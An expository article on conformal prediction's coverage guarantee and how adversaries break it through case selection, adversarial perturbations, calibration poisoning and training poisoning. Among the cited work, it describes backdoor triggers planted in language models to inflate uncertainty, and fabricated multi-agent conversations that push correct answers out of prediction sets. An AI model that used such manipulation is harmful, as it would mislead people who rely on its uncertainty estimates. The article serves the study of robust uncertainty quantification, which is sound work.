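# Why conformal prediction's coverage guarantee does not protect against adversaries

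## Conformal prediction and the exchangeability assumption

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of candidate answers, called a prediction set, that contains the true answer with a probability the user picks in advance, such as 90%. The size of the set reflects how uncertain the prediction is. For example, an image classifier might return the single label "fox squirrel" for a clear photograph and half a dozen animals for a blurred one. The method works with any model and any data distribution, and its guarantee holds for small samples as well as large ones. However, the guarantee requires exchangeability, which means roughly that the new case comes from the same source, in the same way, as the labelled examples used to set the method's cut-off. This is often a fair approximation in ordinary use, but a poor one when someone chooses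 or alters the data to make the method fail.

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), the first book on the subject. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the earliest versions to papers that Vovk and Gammerman wrote with Vladimir Vapnik and Craig Saunders in 1998 and 1999, and describes related older statistical methods such as rank tests. The original form, full conformal prediction, retrains the model for every candidate answer, which is impractical for a large neural network. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, which requires less computation because it trains the model once and sets some labelled data aside. It is now the most widely used version.

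### The procedure for a classifier

Take a classifier that gives every possible label a probability, and choose an error rate $\alpha$. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present the method in roughly these steps:

1. Train the classifier on one part of the labelled data and then leave it alone.
2. Run it on $n$ labelled examples that it has never seen, the calibration set. Give each example a nonconformity score, a number that is high when the label fits the input badly according to the model. The simplest choice is one minus the probability of the true label.
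3. Sort the $n$ scores from smallest to largest. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every candidate label and return all the labels that score at or below $\hat{q}$.

With 999 calibration examples and a 10% error rate, the position in step 3 is $1{,}000 \times 0.9 = 900$, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. For a new photograph, the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.60, "wolf" 0.25, "fox" 0.10 and "cat" 0.05. Their scores are 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95, so the prediction set is {dog, wolf}. This threshold includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. The method works even if the classifier is badly overconfident, because the threshold is based on how low its probabilities for the true labels tended to go on the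 calibration examples.

The calibration examples have to be ones the model did not train on, because models usually fit their training data better than new data. Scores from the training examples would be too low, which would make the threshold too low. The $n+1$ in the formula is a smaller correction that accounts for the new case being one of the draws. With 1,000 calibration examples, the plain 90th percentile would be the 900th score, and a new score would fall at or below it with probability 900/1,001, slightly under 90%. The formula gives the 901st score instead. When the calibration set is very small, the formula can require a score that does not exist. With eight examples and a 10% error rate, the required score would be the ninth smallest of eight. The convention is then to treat the threshold as infinite and return every label.

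The same procedure works with other scores. For numerical predictions, a common score is the distance between the predicted and true values. For classifiers, a popular alternative, adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds up the label probabilities from the most likely label down to the one being scored, which tends to spread errors more evenly between easy and hard inputs. Some papers, including *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012), use conformity scores, where a high value means a good fit. The argument is the same with the order reversed.

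### Exchangeability and the rank proof

Random variables $Z_1, \ldots, Z_m$ are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, that is, if for every permutation $\sigma$ of the indices

$$(Z_1, \ldots, Z_m) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\sigma(m)}),$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same distribution as". Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this. So do cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck, although they are not independent (once the ace of spades is on the table, no later card can be the ace of spades). Having the same distribution one by one is not sufficient, though. Daily temperatures in a perfectly stable climate might all follow one distribution within a season, but neighbouring days resemble each other more than distant ones, and shuffling the days would destroy that pattern.

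The coverage proof needs only this property and some counting. Call the 999 calibration scores $S_1, \ldots, S_{999}$, and let $S_{1000}$ be the score of the test input paired with its true label. Nobody can compute $S_{1000}$ when making the prediction, because the true label is unknown, but it exists. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when $S_{1000} \le \hat{q}$, so the coverage probability is the probability that this inequality holds. Assume for the moment that no two scores are equal.

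Training ended before calibration began, so the score is a fixed function of an input and a label. If the 1,000 labelled examples are exchangeable, applying this function to each of them gives 1,000 exchangeable scores.

*The rank of the test score is uniform.* Let $R$ be the position of the test score when all 1,000 scores are sorted. For any position $r$ from 1 to 1,000, exactly one score is in that position, so the probabilities that it is $S_1, S_2, \ldots, S_{1000}$ add up to one. Under exchangeability, swapping two scores does not change the joint distribution, so these probabilities are equal. Each is therefore 1/1,000, including the probability for the test score, so $P(R = r) = 1/1{,}000$.

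*The threshold corresponds to rank 900.* The threshold is the 900th smallest of the 999 calibration scores, while $R$ is the test score's rank among all 1,000 scores. If $R \le 900$, at most 899 calibration scores lie below the test score, so the 900th smallest lies above it and the true label is included. If $R \ge 901$, at least 900 calibration scores lie below the test score, including the 900th smallest, so the true label is excluded.

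*Adding up.* The true label is in the prediction set exactly when $R$ takes one of the values from 1 to 900, each with probability 1/1,000. With general $n$ and $\alpha$ the same steps give

$$P(S_{n+1} \le \hat{q}) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

which is exactly 900/1,000 here.

When scores can tie, the equality becomes "at least". *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives a short version of the argument, in which breaking ties at random makes the rank uniform again. Whenever the randomised rank is 900 or lower, the test score is at or below the threshold, so ties can add covered cases but cannot remove any. A block of ten equal scores at the threshold could add at most ten ranks, or one percentage point in the example.

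*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) derives most of conformal prediction and the classical rank tests from the same few standard facts about exchangeable variables. The fact most relevant to attacks is that the test score's rank among the calibration scores is uniform. This depends on two premises that are easy to confuse because "exchangeability" covers both. The first is that the 999 calibration scores used to set the threshold belong to examples as they came from the source, and nobody has added, removed or edited any. The second is that the test score is one more draw from the same source, computed with the same scoring function. The procedure enforces neither premise, so a data set that violates them still goes through the four steps and yields a prediction set that looks like any other.

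The link to hypothesis testing clarifies what happens when someone has tampered with a test case. For each candidate label, the method counts the calibration scores that are at least as high as the label's own score, adds one, and divides by 1,000. As Angelopoulos and colleagues show, the result is a p-value for the hypothesis that the input, paired with this label, is exchangeable with the calibration examples. The prediction set consists of the labels with a p-value above 0.1, which in the example means labels whose score at least 100 calibration scores match or exceed. On an ordinary test case, the hypothesis is true for the true label, so the test rejects that label at most 10% of the time, which is the coverage guarantee. On a tampered case, the hypothesis can be false for the true label too. Rejecting the true label is then not an error of the test, even if it harms the user, and the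 10% limit does not apply.

### What the 90% covers

The probability in the theorem is taken over the calibration set and the test case together. If the whole procedure were repeated many times, each time with 999 new calibration examples, a new threshold and one new test case, the prediction set would contain the true label in at least 90% of the repetitions. Statisticians call this marginal coverage because it averages over everything that varies, including the inputs. Coverage for a particular input or subgroup can be well below that average.

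The theorem holds for any data distribution, and the user doesn't need to know which one. It also holds however bad the model is. If the scores were pure noise, each label would fall below the threshold about nine times in ten, so in a problem with ten labels the average prediction set would contain about nine of them. A bad model makes the sets larger and less useful but doesn't change the coverage. Coverage alone therefore doesn't make a procedure useful. For example, ignoring the input and returning all the labels with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise also gives 90% coverage.

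In practice, people calibrate once and then use the same threshold for a long time, so it is natural to ask how good a single calibration set is likely to be. Exchangeability alone is too weak to settle this, but independent draws from one distribution are enough. Suppose also that the scores are continuous, so that ties do not occur, and replace every score by its percentile in the whole population of scores. The 999 percentiles are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage that this calibration set will deliver on future cases is just the percentile at which the threshold has landed, in other words the 900th smallest of 999 uniform random numbers. That quantity follows a well-known distribution, Beta(900, 100). Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is

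$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09}{1001}} \approx 0.0095,$$

so a given calibration set typically delivers coverage within about one percentage point of 90%. With 99 calibration examples the spread would be about three points. Angelopoulos and Bates take about 1,000 examples to be sufficient for most purposes, and note that coverage at that size usually lands between 88% and 92%.

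An unlucky calibration set can push the error rate on future cases above $\alpha$, but Vovk proved a simple bound on how far. For independent data from any distribution, the error rate is at most $\alpha + \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. With $\alpha = 0.1$, 999 calibration examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is just under 14%. It is crude, since the Beta distribution gives a corresponding figure between 11% and 12%.

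Measured coverage varies a little more, because the test sample is finite and all its cases share one threshold, so an unluckily low threshold makes every case less likely to be covered. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derived how the number of covered cases in a batch varies, whatever distribution the data come from. For 999 calibration examples and 1,000 untampered test cases, the covered fraction has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. A single run with 89% coverage would therefore be within normal variation, but 85% would be almost four standard deviations low and would suggest a bug in the code or a violated assumption.

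### Adversarial examples

The best-known way to break a premise is the adversarial example, an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. With image classifiers, the change can be too faint for a person to see. Attackers differ in what they can alter and what they know, but researchers usually start from a clean input $x$, as it came from the data source, and a perturbation set that contains every altered version the attacker may submit. Most often this set is a ball containing all inputs $\tilde{x}$ with $\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \delta$, where the left-hand side is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels and $\delta$ (here a distance) is the attacker's budget. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) explains that a successful attack raises the score of the true label, while the threshold,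 which was computed from clean calibration examples, stays the same. If the photograph in the example shows a wolf, and a faint pattern of noise lowers the classifier's probability for "wolf" from 0.25 to 0.12, the score of the true label rises from 0.75 to 0.88. That is above the threshold of 0.85, so "wolf" drops out of the prediction set. The clean photograph was a draw like the other 999, and the rank of its score was uniform. But the method compares the altered photograph's score with the threshold, and the proof does not limit how often the rank of that score exceeds 900.

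## Coverage on average and coverage on chosen inputs

The 90% in the coverage guarantee is an average over cases drawn at random, so the guarantee doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses which cases the method sees or alters them.

1. The theorem limits the miss rate on draws from one distribution, $P$, which also produced the calibration set. A miss is a prediction set without the true label.
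2. A 10% average miss rate is compatible with a group of cases that the method always misses, as long as the group makes up no more than a tenth of $P$.
3. Someone who can pick cases can submit mostly members of that group.
4. The calibration scores are informative only about inputs of the kind that $P$ produces. An altered input may be of a kind that $P$ practically never produces, and its score can be anything.
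5. So a useful guarantee for attacked cases needs a further assumption, either about how far the attacker's cases can depart from $P$ or about how fast scores can change.

### Selecting cases without altering them

Suppose the attacker submits real, unaltered cases but draws them from a distribution $Q$ instead of $P$. Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of $P$ and $Q$, and suppose $q \le Bp$ everywhere, so that no kind of case is more than $B$ times as common among the attacker's submissions as in ordinary use. The attacker can sample from $Q$ by filtering ordinary cases, examining $B$ of them on average for each one submitted, so $B$ also measures the attacker's effort.

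Fix a calibration set, and let $m(x,y)$ equal 1 if the prediction set for input $x$ omits the true label $y$, and 0 otherwise. The attacker's miss rate is

$$\int m\,q \;=\; \int m\,\frac{q}{p}\,p \;\le\; B\int m\,p .$$

The last integral is the ordinary miss rate for this calibration set. Its average over calibration sets is at most $\alpha$, so the average miss rate under attack is at most $B\alpha$. This bound holds even if the attacker sees the threshold before attacking, because the inequality holds for each calibration set separately. For a single calibration set, the bound from the previous section (an error rate just under 14%, with 95% confidence) is also multiplied by $B$.

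With $\alpha = 0.1$, an attacker limited to $B = 2$ can raise the miss rate to at most 20%, so coverage is at least 80%. At $B = 5$ the bound guarantees only 50% coverage, and at $B = 10$ it guarantees none. An attacker can reach these limits. For example, if the method misses exactly a tenth of ordinary cases, an attacker who submits only the missed cases has $B = 10$ and reduces coverage to zero.

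An adversary who chooses inputs to lower coverage must know which cases the method misses, and these can be hard to identify. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated a pool of four language models to 90% coverage on multiple-choice questions. They then ranked the questions by the probability the models assigned to the correct answer, which requires the answer key. In the lowest tenth, coverage was only 13.4% without any attack, close to the zero that a 90% guarantee allows on a tenth of the questions. When they instead picked the tenth on which the models reported the least confidence, which anyone with access to the system could do, coverage was 92.2%. Low confidence tends to produce larger prediction sets, and the method misses cases where the models are confident and wrong.

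Sometimes the selection takes no skill. A spammer, for example, sends only spam. Vovk tested conformal prediction on a standard collection of emails with a target error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits, the average error rate was 5.75% overall, but 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam. These figures imply that about 39% of the messages were spam, so $B$ is about 2.6 for someone who sends only spam. An overall error rate of 5.75% is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to 15% on spam. Computing a separate threshold for each label reduced the error rate on spam to 5.15%. This worked because the groups were known in advance and the calibration set contained plenty of both.

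Selection can also reduce coverage without an attacker. In *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren (2024) cite an analysis of drug-discovery data in which the researchers looked only at compounds whose prediction set contained just the label "active". These are the compounds a laboratory would want to test next. The nominal error rate was 1%, yet more than 30% of these sets were wrong. If the guarantee held on average, the density-ratio bound implies that such compounds made up at most about one in thirty of all compounds.

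Jin and Ren's method restores coverage for selected cases. For each one, it computes the threshold using only the calibration examples that the same rule would have selected in its place. These examples are exchangeable with the selected case, so the rank proof applies again. The rule can be complicated, but the user has to be able to run it on the calibration examples. A laboratory can do this because it knows how it chooses compounds, but an attacker has no reason to disclose a rule and can change it at any time.

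### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

The obvious defence against selection would be conditional coverage, which means at least 90% coverage for every input instead of 90% on average. An attacker would then gain nothing by selecting inputs. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) motivate this in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* with the example of a doctor who gives patients a predicted range for a drug's effect. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients, so a 23-year-old would reasonably want a stronger guarantee.

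No useful method can achieve exact conditional coverage for every data distribution. Vovk proved a version of this for classifiers, building on work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. Suppose a method has a million labelled examples and guarantees 90% coverage at every input. Consider a region of the input space so small that a random input lands there with probability one in a billion. The chance that any of the million examples lies in it is at most one in a thousand. Now suppose a second distribution is identical to the first except that every input in this region is a cat. Under the second distribution, the method must include "cat" at least 90% of the time for inputs in the region. But the labelled examples are the same under both distributions at least 99.9% of the time, so the method must also include "cat" there at least 89.9% of the time under the first distribution, whatever those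 inputs really show.

The same reasoning applies to every label and to almost every small region, and shrinking the region removes the 0.1% discrepancy. So each label must appear in the prediction set with probability at least 90% at almost every input. With ten labels, prediction sets must contain at least nine on average, which is no better than choosing labels at random. For numerical predictions, the intervals have infinite expected length.

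The proof needs regions of arbitrarily small probability, so it doesn't apply to an input that has positive probability by itself. If exactly the same input recurs often, the method can calibrate on its earlier appearances. This is realistic for a form with three yes-or-no questions. The number of possible digital photographs is also finite, but the same one almost never appears twice by chance.

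Barber and colleagues then asked whether a method could give the weaker guarantee of 90% coverage on every subgroup that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. An ordinary conformal method with error rate $\alpha\delta$ is sufficient, because a subgroup of share $\delta$ corresponds to $B = 1/\delta$ in the density-ratio bound. To guarantee 90% coverage on every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, the method would have to run at 99%. With 999 calibration examples, its threshold would then be the 990th smallest score instead of the 900th. For subgroups as small as a hundredth of the population, the threshold would be the largest calibration score, and for anything smaller it would be infinite. The prediction sets can get very large well before that point.

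For numerical predictions, their main theorem shows that this crude solution is close to the best available. Any method that maintains the coverage guarantee for all subgroups of share $\delta$ produces intervals about as long, on average, as the shortest ones with error rate $\alpha\delta$. The exceptions are variants that do slightly better by sometimes returning an empty set.

Better results are possible for a restricted list of subgroups, such as age bands or the two classes of email, but the list has to be simple relative to the amount of data. One possible list contains every subgroup of the form "all inputs within some distance of a given point". Barber and colleagues show that with $n$ examples, this list is too complex once the inputs have $2n+1$ dimensions, at least if the guarantee has to hold for all exchangeable data. With 999 examples, that means 1,999 dimensions, and even a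 colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072.

Average coverage limits how many inputs can have low coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, shows that coverage is at least $1-\alpha/\delta$ on all but a share $\delta$ of inputs. For $\alpha = 0.1$, at least half of all inputs have coverage of 80% or more, and at least four fifths have 50% or more. The bound falls to zero at $\delta = 0.1$, so the worst tenth of inputs can still have no coverage at all, which is consistent with the impossibility result.

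Colombo also gives a sharper bound for methods whose coverage varies little between inputs. At a 5% error rate, his estimates of the variance of coverage on four data sets range from 0.007 to 0.015. A true variance of 0.01 would mean at least 51% coverage on 95% of inputs, a share for which the simpler bound gives no guarantee. But his estimate of coverage at a point averages over its nearest neighbours in the data (about eight for one set of small images), so it can miss the kind of pocket an attacker would look for, where failures are confined to a region that is narrow compared with the distance between examples. The version of the bound that uses these estimates assumes a known limit on their error at every input.

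Even exact conditional coverage, if achievable, would protect only against an adversary who selects inputs without altering them. Its definition allows coverage to fail on a set of inputs with probability zero under $P$, and it assumes that each input has the label that naturally goes with it. An altered input can lie in that set, and it keeps the true label of the clean input it came from.

### Altering inputs

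Suppose that inputs are lists of real numbers drawn from a distribution with a density, and that each input has one true label, which tiny changes to the input don't affect. Take two score functions. With the first, moving an input by some distance changes its scores by no more than that distance. The second agrees with the first almost everywhere, differing only on inputs whose coordinates are all rational numbers. On those inputs, it gives the true label the maximum score of 1 and some wrong label a score of 0.

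The rational points have probability zero, so with probability one no calibration example is among them. Both functions therefore produce the same calibration scores, the same threshold (say 0.85) and the same prediction sets for ordinary test cases, so no test on clean data, however large, could distinguish them.

But the rational points are also dense, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to any input, so an attacker who can move inputs by a billionth can always reach one. With the first score function, this raises scores by a billionth at most, and coverage stays at about 90%. With the second, every true label gets a score of 1 and drops out of the prediction set, the wrong label takes its place, and coverage falls to zero. Any lower bound on coverage under attack that uses only clean data has to hold for both score functions, so it has to be zero.

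The density-ratio bound does not apply here, because the attacker's inputs all lie in a set that has probability zero under $P$, so no finite $B$ satisfies the condition. An attacker who only selects inputs can find the misses that the method already makes, which are a fixed share of ordinary cases for each calibration set. Altering inputs can create new misses.

The comparison with rational numbers goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), one of the first papers on adversarial examples. It suggested that adversarial inputs might have extremely low probability and yet be dense, which would explain why networks do well on test sets but fail next to almost every test image. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turned the analogy into an explicit classifier that sorts numbers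 into positive and negative, and is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one. Its accuracy on random real numbers is perfect. The paper then asks why a trained network would behave so strangely.

Real networks are also usually continuous, so they can't fail only at isolated points. Every number on a computer is rational, so nobody could run the experiment as described.

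The argument also works with a continuous score function, without isolated points. Suppose the inputs are single numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the slowly changing score function is given a narrow spike at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99. Each spike is 0.00002 wide, and at its tip the true label has a score of 1. The fifty spikes together take up a thousandth of the inputs, so on average one of 999 calibration examples falls into a spike, and in more than a third of calibration sets none does. Clean coverage hardly changes. But every input is within 0.01 of a tip, so an attacker who can move inputs by that much can reduce coverage to zero.

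The spikes in this example are extremely steep, but in high dimensions they don't have to be. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by $2^{3072}$. If the inputs were spread evenly, spikes with a radius a quarter of a small attack budget could be within reach of every input and still take up a negligible share of the space. The score would then rise over a distance comparable to the attacker's budget, without a jump.

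*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) also proves that some methods produce such pockets on their own. It studies classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, including the wrong labels in any noisy data set. These classifiers repeat the mistake in a small region around each wrongly labelled training example. With more data, the total probability of these regions can shrink to zero, so that accuracy on random inputs approaches the best possible. But wrongly labelled examples also appear in every part of the space, so eventually there is an error within any given distance of every input.

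This result makes the thought experiment less artificial, but it probably doesn't fully explain adversarial examples in practice. The proof covers the space with small balls and requires a wrong label near each one, which would take an impossible amount of data in thousands of dimensions. In *Fit without fear*, Belkin (2021) expects that several mathematical effects combine to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin prefer a different explanation, in which natural images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. The boundary between two classes can separate the images on the sheet correctly and still run very close to the sheet, so that a small step off the sheet crosses the boundary. A random step would rarely go in the right direction, which fits the observation that networks tolerate random noise much better than targeted changes.

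Which account is right matters little for the coverage guarantee. In all of them, the calibration scores come from ordinary inputs and don't limit the scores of inputs a short distance away. That limit has to come from elsewhere, such as the design of the score function or an analysis of the network. Gendler and colleagues require that no alteration within the attacker's budget raise a score by more than some constant $M$. They note that this constant is generally unknown for modern deep networks, and a later section covers methods for obtaining one. A known $M$ gives a lower bound on coverage under attack. For example, if the threshold is 0.85 and $M = 0.10$, a true label whose clean score is 0.75 or less stays in the prediction set under any alteration within the budget. If 78% of clean cases have such a score, coverage under attack is at least 78%.

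### Counting the cases that cross the threshold

How much coverage an attack destroys depends only on which scores cross the threshold. Let $S$ be the score of the true label on the clean input and $\tilde S$ its score on the altered one. Hu and Su give the exact relation:

$$P(S \le \hat q) - P(\tilde S \le \hat q) \;=\; P(S \le \hat q < \tilde S) \;-\; P(\tilde S \le \hat q < S).$$

The coverage lost to an attack equals the share of cases it pushes over the threshold minus the share it brings back under. Cases covered both before and after the attack count equally toward both coverage rates, so they cancel in the difference.

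Here are ten invented cases with a threshold of 0.85:

| Case | Clean score | Score after attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | stays covered |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | pushed out |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | stays covered |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | stays covered |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.88 | pushed out |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.55 | stays covered |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.91 | pushed out |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.84 | stays covered |
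| 9 | 0.84 | 0.86 | pushed out |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.80 | pulled back |

Nine of the ten cases are covered before the attack and six afterwards. Four lose coverage and one gains it, so coverage falls by 30 percentage points. A change in a case's score affects its coverage only if the score crosses the threshold. Case 3 stays covered although its score moves by 0.60, while case 9 loses coverage after a move of 0.02.

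The attack in case 10 backfires, which can happen when the attacker doesn't know the true label or has another goal. In Hu and Su's main experiment, which gave language models fabricated messages from other models, the attack removed the true label from the prediction set in 19.8% of cases and restored it in 3.2%, so coverage fell by 16.6 percentage points. An attacker who knows the scores and labels would leave the missed cases alone, so the attack would restore none. The largest possible loss of coverage is therefore the share of cases that are covered when clean but missed under at least one alteration in the perturbation set.

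The relation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any score function and any attack. It can't be used to predict how many scores will cross the threshold, since that depends on the model and the attacker, but it does show how selection and alteration combine. Suppose an attacker targets 5% of incoming cases, from a group with clean coverage of only 80%. The attack removes coverage from 45% of the group and restores it to 5%, so coverage in the group falls to 40%. Of the 50-point gap to 90%, selection accounts for 10 points and alteration for 40. Because the group is only 5% of all cases, those 40 points lower overall coverage by just 2 points, from 90% to 88%. On a test sample of 1,000 cases, 88% would be within the normal variation described in the previous section, so someone watching only the average might not notice the attack.

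### What remains true under attack

None of this contradicts the coverage theorem. The guarantee still holds for any new case that is exchangeable with an intact calibration set and reaches the method unaltered, whatever happens to other cases.

If an attacker looks through the incoming cases and alters the 10% that are easiest to break, the unattacked 90% are no longer a random sample. This selection has $B = 1/0.9$, so their miss rate can be as high as 11.1%. If the attacker picks cases at random, or adds new ones without altering the natural ones, the unattacked cases keep the full guarantee.

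If an attacker alters at most a share $\lambda$ of the incoming cases, the overall miss rate is at most $\alpha + \lambda$, because every miss is either a case the method would have missed anyway or one the attacker altered. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 5% of cases under attack, overall coverage is at least 85%, even if every attack causes a miss. Coverage on the attacked 5% can be as low as zero without violating the theorem.

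## Threat models: what an attacker can change, know and want

Each bound in the previous section depended on an assumption about how common an attacker can make a kind of case, how far the attacker can raise a score, or what share of cases the attacker can alter. Security researchers call a full statement of such assumptions a threat model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It uses two stages, training and deployment. Conformal prediction adds a calibration stage between them, and the same act can do different damage before and after calibration.

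For a conformal system, a threat model needs five items:

1. what the attacker can alter, which may be the test input, the context in which the model reads it, the features or labels of calibration examples, or the training data;
2. how much of it, often expressed as a distance for each input or a number of examples;
3. when, relative to calibration;
4. what the attacker knows, for example the model's weights, the true labels or the threshold;
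5. what the attacker wants.

Hu and Su describe an attacker on a group of language models in roughly these terms. The attacker controls the messages that a model receives from other models, but not the question. The budget is a fabricated six-turn conversation in which every participant gives the same wrong answer. The attack comes after calibration, and the attacker knows neither the model's weights nor the calibration data. The goal is to get the correct answer out of the prediction set. (Asserting a wrong answer does require recognising one, but with four options a random pick is wrong three times in four.)

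The timing of an attack can matter more than the size of the change. Suppose an attacker tampers with a classifier so that it outputs random probabilities. If this happens before calibration, the threshold adapts and coverage stays at 90%. If it happens after calibration, the old threshold is applied to a different model's scores, and the theorem no longer guarantees any minimum coverage.

Secrecy offers limited protection. Hu and Su compared attackers who could read the system's reported confidence with attackers who never queried it and chose their questions using a similar model of their own. Coverage on the chosen questions fell by 40 percentage points with access to the system's confidence and by 36 without it. A later section covers what attackers gain from knowing the threshold.

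### Three goals

An attacker's most obvious goal is to exclude the true answer from the prediction set. NIST would class this as an integrity violation, in which the system produces wrong outputs that suit the attacker.

Another goal is to enlarge the prediction sets until they are useless. Many proposed systems act automatically when the set has a single label and otherwise pass the case to a person, so an attacker can overload the reviewers by doing this. This is closer to what NIST calls an availability breakdown, meaning interference with other people's access to a service.

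An attacker may also want to lower coverage for one subgroup while keeping average coverage high. In Hu and Su's experiment, attacking the 10% of questions with the lowest reported confidence cut coverage on those questions from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%.

Defences that stop an attacker from excluding the true label usually make the prediction sets larger, which can help an attacker who wants large sets. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) therefore defines two properties. A prediction set is coverage reliable if no attack within the budget can remove a label from it, and size reliable if no such attack can add one. Both properties apply to each individual set, which is much stricter than a condition on the average.

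Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack on set size itself. Given an image with true label $y$, the attacker looks for an altered image $\tilde x$ within the budget that maximises

$$\sum_k \sigma\!\left(\frac{f_k(\tilde x)-f_y(\tilde x)}{T}\right).$$

Here $f_k$ is the model's output for label $k$, $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1, and $T$ controls how gradual the step is. The sum roughly counts the labels with a higher output than the true label. With a score based on the model's output for each label, any prediction set that contains the true label must also contain all of these labels. The attacker therefore needs to know the true label, but not the threshold or the error rate.

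Bao and colleagues altered both the calibration and test images, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. They tested a classifier made more robust with TRADES, a standard way of training on altered images. Its average prediction set grew from 1.51 to 4.02 labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and from 8.81 to 32.30 on the hundred-class version, CIFAR-100. Coverage stayed between 89.6% and 90.5%. The attack's special objective added little, since a general-purpose attack that only tries to cause misclassification produced average sets of 3.97 and 32.04 labels. If only the test images had been altered, the threshold would have stayed at its clean level, and the attack would mainly have reduced coverage.

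### Which premise each attack removes

The two premises of the rank proof are called the calibration premise and the test premise in the table. The calibration premise is that the calibration examples are intact. The test premise is that the test case is untouched, comes from the same source as the calibration examples, and is scored by the same function.

| Attack | Timing | Premise removed |
|---|---|---|
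| Altering the test input (evasion) | after calibration | test premise |
| Altering the context around the input | after calibration | test premise: the scoring function has in effect changed |
| Choosing which cases to submit (selection) | after calibration | test premise: the cases come from another distribution |
| Tampering with the model | after calibration | test premise |
| Adding, deleting, editing or relabelling calibration examples | before the threshold is fixed | calibration premise |
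| Planting a backdoor and adding its trigger to test inputs | before and after calibration | test premise, for inputs with the trigger |
| Poisoning only the training data, with split conformal prediction | before calibration | neither |
| Altering calibration and test inputs in the same way | before and after calibration | neither: altered inputs are now the common source |

An attack that breaks one of the guarantee's premises can lower coverage, but it doesn't have to. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted backdoors in four language models that raised the models' uncertainty. They fine-tuned each model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a trigger. The trigger could be as small as "The answer is" in place of "Answer:". On those questions, the training pushed the probabilities of the six options towards equality while keeping the original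 answer on top. The attack counted as successful on a question if it both enlarged the conformal set and spread the probabilities more evenly. With a short text trigger, it succeeded on every test question for three models and on 97.2% for the fourth. Larger sets contain the true answer more often, so coverage on triggered questions would tend to rise.

But this depends on the threshold. Six equally likely options each have a simple score of about 0.83, so the prediction set contains all six if the threshold is higher and is empty if it is lower.

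### Poisoning only the training data

An attack that leaves both premises intact is harder to notice because the theorem still holds. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) built the first such attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*.

In split conformal prediction, the poisoned model is fixed before calibration begins, and the calibration examples and test case are untouched. The rank proof therefore still applies, even if the attacker chose the model's weights directly. For this reason, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, exclude training attacks and consider only poisoning of the calibration data.

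The argument fails if the attacker can tailor the model to the calibration examples. Adding copies of those examples to the training data would make the model fit them unusually well, so the threshold would be too low. The argument also fails for full conformal prediction, which compares the test case with the training examples. Altering the training examples removes the calibration premise, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

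The theorem guarantees coverage for a randomly drawn case, but the attacker in Li and colleagues' study wants to change the size of the prediction sets for particular target images without changing the model's top answer. In the main setting, this attacker cannot see the victim's model or training data or alter the test images, but has a similar data set and can add some altered images to the data the victim collects. When the aim is larger sets, the attack's objective also rewards correct top answers and keeping the true label in the set, to make the attack less conspicuous.

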